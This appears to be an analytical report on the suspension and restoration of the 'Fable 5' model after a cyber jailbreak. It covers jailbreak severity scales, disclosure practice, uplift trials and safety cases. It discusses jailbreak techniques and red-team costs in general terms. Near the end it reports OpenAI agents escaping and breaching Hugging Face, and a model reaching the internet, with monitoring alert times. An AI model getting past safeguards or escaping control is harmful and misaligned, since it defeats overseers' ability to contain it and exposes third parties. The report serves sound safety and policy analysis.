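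Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick, in his letter, credited the talks with "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing the security of models. Officials were deciding which users to trust. They can't have applied a test of jailbreak resistance, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to break.

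The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. President Trump, who had once called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", now said Amodei had "responded very responsibly", according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. No outside group has published its own measurement, and the figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it.

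Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about at least the second part. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that the new classifier catches the technique, but its extra false positives send some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account can find every flaw in the Amazon report and write the same exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards block them. If Anthropic is right that the technique never gave access to Fable 5's special abilities, the new classifier prevents very little harm. It is more useful if the technique would have worked on harder code, which Amazon's test did not rule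 out.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this view and had good reason to share it. If CAISI did rate the original safeguards that highly, the Commerce Department had shut down a model that was already well protected.

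Anthropic also promised government officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards when a model is a real advance in areas that matter for national security. Its staff will work alongside officials during testing. The company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let it test the fixes, and share reports on attackers before publishing them. It will also provide teams and computing power for joint research. Separately, it opened a public programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5. The commitments to the government should help it learn about problems from its own tests instead of from a call with Amazon, but they don't make the model harder to jailbreak.

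### The standard that officials applied

Fable 5 was still vulnerable to jailbreaks when the government let it return. On the day officials lifted the controls, Anthropic repeated that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, including some harmful ones. If some officials had asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass, they dropped the demand or settled for less.

Their actions suggest a more ordinary standard. Anthropic had to block the known technique, let the government test the result and agree to closer cooperation. People treat browser flaws in roughly the same way, and a developer can meet this standard. It's less clear how much each requirement mattered. The fix was narrow, and Anthropic could probably have made it without three weeks of negotiation, so the promises and the better relationship may have mattered more. The government may also have improved the protection of its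 own systems in the meantime, as the official quoted on the first day had wanted.

Developers can't tell from the outcome what would trigger another shutdown. Anthropic wrote in the same post that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that it had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

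## How severe is a given jailbreak?

Anthropic and other companies began drafting a standard scale for rating jailbreaks. Developers need one even when no government is involved, because testers can find jailbreaks faster than engineers can fix them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro from one round of testing. Many of these probably exploit the same few weaknesses, since FAR.AI built them by combining techniques from a single list, but developers still have to decide which weaknesses to fix first.

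Fixing a jailbreak can also make a model less useful. The classifier that stops Amazon's technique on Fable 5 also blocks some routine coding, and a developer that responded this way to every minor jailbreak would soon have a model that few programmers wanted. A severity rating helps the developer decide which jailbreaks to fix now, which to leave until the next round of training, and which to accept.

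### The software precedent

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether they need a password or a victim's help, and how much damage they can do to the system and its data. Scores of 9 and above are Critical and scores below 4 are Low, so a hospital with 300 unpatched flaws and two engineers can start with the Critical ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

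Jailbreaks need their own severity scale. Exploiting a software flaw gives an attacker some control over the software, but jailbreaking a model gives him its help, which may add little to what he could already do. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, therefore both built their 2026 frameworks around capability gain, their term for uplift.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

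| Axis | What raters judge | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
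| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns a known jailbreak into a working attack | The user needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or as good as public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at handling language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might produce excellent exploits but work only for a handful of specialists.

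The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws in a program, but only three are real. An expert could pick out the three, but a novice couldn't, so the attacker needs much of the expertise the model was meant to supply. Anthropic would give this jailbreak a lower score than one that got the model to list only the three real ones.

If capability gain is zero, the rater assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which people can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others.

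The one-way rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result after scoring, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a rating that the formula set too high.

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs used to record their activity, and it let attackers run commands on other people's machines.

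If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a large share of the world's business software, and the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets the same output from a present-day model is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

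The flaw itself still has a CVSS base score of 10, the maximum, and a company that runs an old copy of Log4j is as exposed as ever. An optional part of CVSS lowers a flaw's score while no working attack is known, so the score can rise as attack tools spread, whereas the spread of tools lowers a CJS rating. Both make sense, because CVSS measures the danger to whoever runs the software and CJS measures what the model adds to what attackers already have. A security manager who took "CJS-0" to mean that the flaw was harmless would be badly mistaken.

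### The Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Anthropic is a member of the Forum. The four factors that Kumari lists are close to those in Anthropic's draft: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that raters score each factor from 0 to 3 and measure capability gain against a baseline that moves as other tools improve.

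The main difference is how the scores combine. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. A jailbreak that unlocks very little can't get a high rating just because it is public and easy to use, and one that unlocks a great deal can't get a low rating just because few people know about it.

The Forum describes version 1.0 as an initial release. It plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. It would help if those trials tested whether two teams rating the same jailbreak separately arrive at the same level. If they don't, governments and companies can't use the scale to settle arguments.

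### Scoring the Amazon finding

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension is a good test of these scales, because Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious it was. The scores below are illustrative and come from neither Anthropic nor the Forum. They use an assumed range of 0 to 4 for each of the four CJS axes.

| Axis | If the technique yields only what weaker models can do | If it also makes Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model can |
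|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | not scored | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | not scored | 2 |
| Discoverability | not scored | 3 |
| Total | none | 12 out of 16 |

Breadth is 3 because a programmer can ask a model to fix almost any kind of flaw. Ease of weaponisation is only 2 because Amazon's researchers had to turn the model's answers into scripts by hand. Discoverability is 3 because news reports soon revealed the general idea, though not the exact prompts.

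In the first case the jailbreak is CJS-0, and a developer could reasonably leave it alone. The level in the second case depends on how totals convert to levels. If CJS-1 to CJS-4 each covered four points, a total of 12 would be High. The two columns describe the same prompts and model, and differ only in the result of trying the technique on harder code, which Amazon's researchers didn't do.

Anthropic's public position matches the first column. The officials who worried about any gap in a model at Mythos's level were in effect assuming something like the second. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one number. They would still have needed testing to find out who was right, but a few days of it could have been enough.

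### Adding up the scores

Suppose instead that the technique gave novices a little help and experts none, for a capability gain of 1. The other scores stay the same, so the total is 9, which is also High if each level covers four points. Raising the capability gain from 0 to 1 would then move the jailbreak from CJS-0 to CJS-3, while the next three points wouldn't change its level. Raters couldn't correct this, because they can't lower a level. The Forum's ceiling prevents the problem by limiting the rating when the gain is small, whatever the other scores are.

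The underlying problem is that these scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A jailbreak that scores 4 for breadth is broader than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as broad, and nobody has shown that a point of breadth matters as much as a point of discoverability.

Adding the scores can still be reasonable if each point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. If every extra point on any axis triples the expected harm, three extra points make it 27 times as large. Adding the scores then ranks jailbreaks correctly, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it calls its scale logarithmic in spirit. The rule for zero capability gain also fits, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. But the rubrics would have to make each point worth roughly the same factor, and that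 would take data on real misuse.

0DIN, a programme started by Mozilla that pays people for jailbreaks, uses explicit weights. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the technique works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and F is fidelity, or how much of the prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. By the same formula, a technique that worked on every company, model and subject but with only 20% fidelity would score 7.6. That ranking seems wrong when an attacker needs a complete answer, but the formula lets critics see which weight to dispute.

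The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do. A jailbreak that made every model output a full Log4Shell exploit would score 10 today, just as it would have in 2021, so the score is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating harm.

### A baseline that moves

Rating a jailbreak by how much it helps attackers beyond existing tools can hide the combined effect of several poorly protected models. Suppose five companies each release a model that can write a new kind of exploit, and all five have weak safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other four. All five jailbreaks get the lowest rating, even though attackers are far better off than before the models were released. Judging a release by its marginal risk creates the same problem.

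The Log4Shell example makes the moving baseline look more harmless than it is. Its rating falls to zero partly because defenders now have scanners and patches. In the Amazon case, Anthropic pointed to other models that could find the same flaws, but attackers can use those models too. The rating falls by the same amount whether the baseline rises because defenders have caught up or because attackers have.

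It is also unclear what belongs in the baseline. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If a rival's model refuses to write an exploit but costs $58 to jailbreak, an attacker can still get the exploit from it, but only by jailbreaking it first. A rater who includes jailbroken rivals will find that most jailbreaks add very little, and everyone's ratings will depend on the safeguards of the weakest major developer. Raters could avoid much of this by comparing a model with what its rivals do when their safeguards are working. They would still count everything open-weight models can do without safeguards, because nobody can restore those safeguards once they are removed.

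Severity ratings also need dates. A rating from July may be too high by December if a new open-weight model has matched the jailbroken model's capabilities, so a developer that uses ratings to prioritize fixes has to rescore old findings.

### Developers grading themselves

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models themselves, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems.

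Public rubrics like Anthropic's are an improvement because outsiders can apply them and publish a different rating. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, since a company that wants a low rating can start with a low score for capability gain. Outsiders also have difficulty checking that score if they can't access the model without its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and published statistics would include the decision to overrule.

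### Cyber only

Both frameworks rate only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. That is a sensible place to start, because testers can measure capability gain fairly directly by giving several models the same code and seeing which ones find the flaws. They can't safely do the same with a pathogen, so to measure the gain from a biology jailbreak, they would have to compare groups of people working with and without the model on harmless substitutes for the real task.

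Other schemes cover more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its scoring to illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each subject has its own fidelity score from 0 to 100. But fidelity measures how much prohibited content a model produces, which is a poor measure of harm when the content is a drug recipe that anyone can find online. Developers still have no agreed way to tell governments how bad a jailbreak is for biological and chemical weapons, where one success could matter most.

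### What happens after a report

A researcher who finds a jailbreak needs a way to report it to someone who can fix it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete reporting route in August 2026. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. The agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

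Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the suspension, is much less restrictive. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without well-paid legitimate channels may sell jailbreaks to criminals.

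Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google has said that jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix and that users should report them through its products. Users who do this can mark a single answer as unsafe but cannot describe the technique that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 within three weeks, which supports their view, at least for known techniques.

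In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gives researchers. He included screenshots with redacted evidence of detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. The company may have too few people reading its mail, but he and Gleave suspect that developers also fear lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

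Software companies and researchers settled many of these disputes decades ago. A researcher reports a flaw privately, waits a few months while the company repairs it, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed such reports to every affected company and published advisories after the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, with one rubric, bounties that developers fund jointly, and public figures on how long each company takes to fix the jailbreaks it learns about, which outsiders can't currently see. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several US universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to respond.

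The software custom of publishing a flaw once it is repaired doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks. Publication prompts software customers to install the update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The repair may also miss new versions of the attack, so publishing the full technique can still help attackers months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore let companies keep prompts and harmful outputs secret while researchers describe their findings in general terms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already share jailbreaks and other weaknesses through a channel described in its *Progress Update*, but researchers outside those companies can't see how much they use it.

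Even when a developer has a formal route for reporting jailbreaks, researchers may not know whether it has acted on their reports. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relays one such complaint from December. The researcher had worked with colleagues at CERT's parent institute and found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic marked his reports as "resolved", but that when he retried one of those two methods months later, the same prompts still worked and the company didn't answer his messages.

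This is one man's account, and Anthropic may have meant only that it had closed the case. Across the models he tested, the answers ranged from recipes for petrol bombs, which are easy to find elsewhere, to advice on enriching uranium for weapons. Neither severity framework covers these answers, because none of them concerns a cyberattack.

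## How can the risk that remains be estimated?

A severity rating covers one jailbreak, but before releasing a model, a developer needs to estimate how much harm people are likely to do with the whole system in a year, including through undiscovered jailbreaks. Nobody can measure this in advance, so estimators break it into parts they can study separately.

### Four numbers

The simplest model multiplies four numbers:

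expected added harm per year = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × harm per success

The third number is uplift, how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success. It excludes attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to use a model for some kind of attack. The safeguards stop all but 2% of them, so four get the help they want. If that help raises each person's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the model adds 0.02 successes a year (4 × 0.005). If each success causes $10 billion of harm, the expected added harm is $200 million a year.

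All of these figures are invented, and an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. If the true uplift is a tenth of the estimate, the result is $20 million, and if it is ten times the estimate, the result is $2 billion. Errors in different terms can partly cancel out. If each of the four numbers could independently be off by a factor of about three in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of about ten.

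Uncertainty can also raise the expected harm. Suppose experts think uplifts of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 percentage points are equally likely. The average is 1.85 points, so the expected harm is $740 million, and almost all of it comes from the 5-point case. A developer that used the middle value would estimate $200 million.

The yearly average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm would be spread over time. At 0.02 added successes a year, about 98 years in 100 would pass without one, and the harm in each of the others would be at least $10 billion. A model that led to 20,000 extra frauds a year of $10,000 each would have the same expected yearly harm of $200 million, but a society can absorb steady losses from fraud much more easily than a sudden catastrophe. It therefore helps to also state the chance of at least one added success, which in this example is about 2% in a year and 18% in ten years.

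The four numbers can also change after release. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards could rise from 2% to nearly 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, expected harm would then be $10 billion a year until the developer blocked the jailbreak.

### Where the numbers come from

Estimates of how many people will attempt an attack come mainly from threat intelligence, meaning records of past attacks kept by police, security companies and government agencies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found large gaps in these records. Attackers reveal little, and usually only their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources differ widely on the same statistic. Ransomware attacks are at least common enough to count, but attempts to start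 a pandemic are so rare that any yearly number is mostly guesswork.

Red-teaming can help estimate the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, but testers usually report their results in hours or dollars. AISI's expert needed about seven hours to break one system, and FAR.AI put the price of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58. Converting these figures into a share requires estimating how long real attackers would keep trying and how skilled they are. Seven hours of work might deter a casual attacker, but it would hardly delay someone who expects to spend months building a weapon.

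Past incidents give some idea of how much harm a successful attack does, though the worst possible attack may do far more harm than any on record. Uplift is the hardest of the four to observe because measuring it requires a comparison group without the model, which GAO's investigation lacked.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use.

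Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimated what attackers might gain once they had bypassed the classifiers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

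In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The invented example's uplift of 0.5 percentage points would be far harder to detect. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing 6.6% from 7.1%. Trials like this can rule out very large effects, but an effect much too small for them to detect could still matter if each success did enormous harm.

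Using the trial's result in the four-number model also requires a baseline, which is the chance that a novice without AI would carry out the attack. If that chance were 1%, a ratio of 1.4 would add 0.4 percentage points and a ratio of 2.62 would add about 1.6. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the expected harm would be about $160 million or $650 million a year. The trial provides no evidence on whether 1% is the right baseline for a real attack.

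The result may understate how much AI can now help a novice. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Many also made limited use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More experienced users might get more out of the same models, although participants who used them more heavily did no better at growing cells.

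In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier AI models, helped fund the trial. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

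The trial also tested how well experts can predict uplift. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The results make a gain of 15 percentage points very unlikely, but they don't rule out the experts' prediction that AI would make success a little over twice as likely. The experts' clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the tasks are for novices, with or without AI.

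### From red-team hours to expected harm

A developer can combine evidence of this kind in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which calls for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In the simplest safety case for an AI model, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

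*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must show that the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

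Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered along the way. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the safeguarded assistant, and the developer records how many each of them has obtained over time. Whenever the developer would have closed a red-teamer's account, it leaves the account open and adds the time needed to get a replacement, which a separate team has measured. The result is a curve, E(r), that gives the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

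The experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards. They also estimate how long novices would persist before giving up. If a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r), so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant, and p_post is the chance with the protected one. Novices can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes them longer, and some will give up first.

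To find the yearly risk in each situation, the developer averages the chance of success over how long novices persist:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm per success, and f(t) is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend. The added risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

Suppose half of novices give up after 50 days and half after 150, and each day of useful work with the assistant requires two more days of getting past its safeguards. A novice who spends 150 days then makes only as much progress as they would have made in 50 days without the safeguards.

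| Situation | Chance of success after 50 days | After 150 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.25% |

The unprotected assistant adds 2.9 percentage points and the protected one adds 0.65, so the safeguards remove more than three-quarters of the uplift. They do this only by taking up the attacker's time, so a novice willing to spend 450 days could reach the same 5% as someone with 150 days and no safeguards.

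This is more realistic than assuming that a fixed share of attackers get through, because persistent attackers usually get through eventually. But Clymer and colleagues assume that time is the only thing the assistant changes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can choose values that make the estimate err on the side of caution.

Safeguards can also fail after release, so the developer keeps paying red-teamers to look for new attacks and watches for jailbreaks that others publish or sell. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

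Both periods depend on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say their approach is hard to justify when an attacker can do great harm quickly or with only a few requests. This is a serious limitation for cyberattacks, because someone who gets a working exploit from a model might need only hours to use it. Anthropic took less than three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a fix, which would be too slow in such a case.

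The written safety case arranges all of this as a tree of claims. The top claim, that the added risk stays below the limit, depends on several others: that no other route to harm is dangerous enough to matter, that the tests don't understate the danger, and that the developer will respond in time and keep the safeguards running. Each of these depends on smaller claims. For example, the tests would understate the danger if the red-teamers didn't try hard, so the developer hires people with proven skill, pays them well for successful attacks and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

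Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easy to find. The evidence listed for both the uplift model's assumptions and its inputs is "expert assessment", so the tree is only as reliable as judgements like the ones that Hong and colleagues' trial called into question. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

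### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, focus on attacks rather than safeguards. They built nine models of cybercrime and espionage, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

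They estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and stealing data. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so a small improvement at each one can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack works. For instance, an attack with five steps that each succeed 60% of the time works about 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack works about 17% of the time.

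The team's baseline was data from before criminals made much use of AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the numbers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular test problems. In a procedure called a Delphi study, each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed the results with the others and then revised the estimates. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

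Asking people for thousands of such estimates would have taken too long, so for the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On these estimates, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues think the fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the extreme values that had pulled the baseline average up.

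The estimates also depended heavily on the choice of experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for an AI-assisted attacker that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

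Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They find comparisons more useful, such as which steps of an attack benefit most from AI, because defenders can use these to set priorities. They also say that the worst attacks probably account for much of the expected damage, and that asking experts for averages captures those attacks poorly. Decision-makers may benefit more from an estimate of the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

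The nine models do not account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, through either a jailbreak or an altered open-weight model. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets access, which is the second number in the simple model above. Clymer and colleagues' red-team curves are one way to estimate that chance.

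A developer would also need a different baseline. Murray and colleagues compare a world with AI-assisted attackers to one where AI gives attackers no real help, so the uplift they estimate is the effect of AI in general. That effect can be large even when one more release adds little risk.

### What developers publish

Developers' public safety policies mostly follow an if-then pattern, according to Murray and colleagues. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the developer adds specified safeguards. This approach is easier than estimating harm, but it can't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

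Anthropic followed this pattern in 2025. According to Clymer and colleagues, the company first warned that its next model might well need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and later activated them. The launch announcement and system card for Fable 5 give results such as the hours outside testers spent looking for a universal jailbreak and the model's performance on cyber tasks with its classifiers running. These results help estimate the middle two numbers in the simple model, the share of attackers who get through and what they gain. They don't indicate how many people will try or how much harm a successful attack would do.

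OpenAI separates the evidence in a similar way. In April 2025, it said it would write one report on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and another on how well its safeguards worked. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and "assesses residual risk". Under its framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the people applying the framework judge how much is sufficient.

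OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These reviews also cover what a model might do without any attacker, a concern since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

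Some of OpenAI's evidence is the kind a safety case needs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, the monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

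Comparing the time to an alert with the time to serious harm follows the reasoning Clymer and colleagues use for their one-month response. The September case is better evidence than the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened at Hugging Face when it tested the new system on that incident. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI, and two incidents are too few to establish how often the monitoring would miss something.

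Estimates made before release also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began using it. The company's earlier tests hadn't captured these failures, so no estimate based on those tests would have included them. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

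### False precision

With inputs this poor, a figure such as $200 million a year can look like a measurement when it is mostly guesswork. Readers may remember the number and forget the caveats. A developer that wants to release a model can also adjust an input slightly to get the answer it needs. If it lowered the uplift in the first example from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, the expected harm would fall to $80 million, and no existing trial could show that the change was wrong. Expert reviewers may not correct the result either. Murray and colleagues worry that reviewers drift towards the figures in a finished model.

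These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but a developer that refuses to give one still relies on assumptions about the risk. If it releases the model, it is acting as if few enough people will try, or few enough will succeed, for the harm to be tolerable. Calling the risk "low" makes those assumptions harder to check. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with purely verbal assessments.

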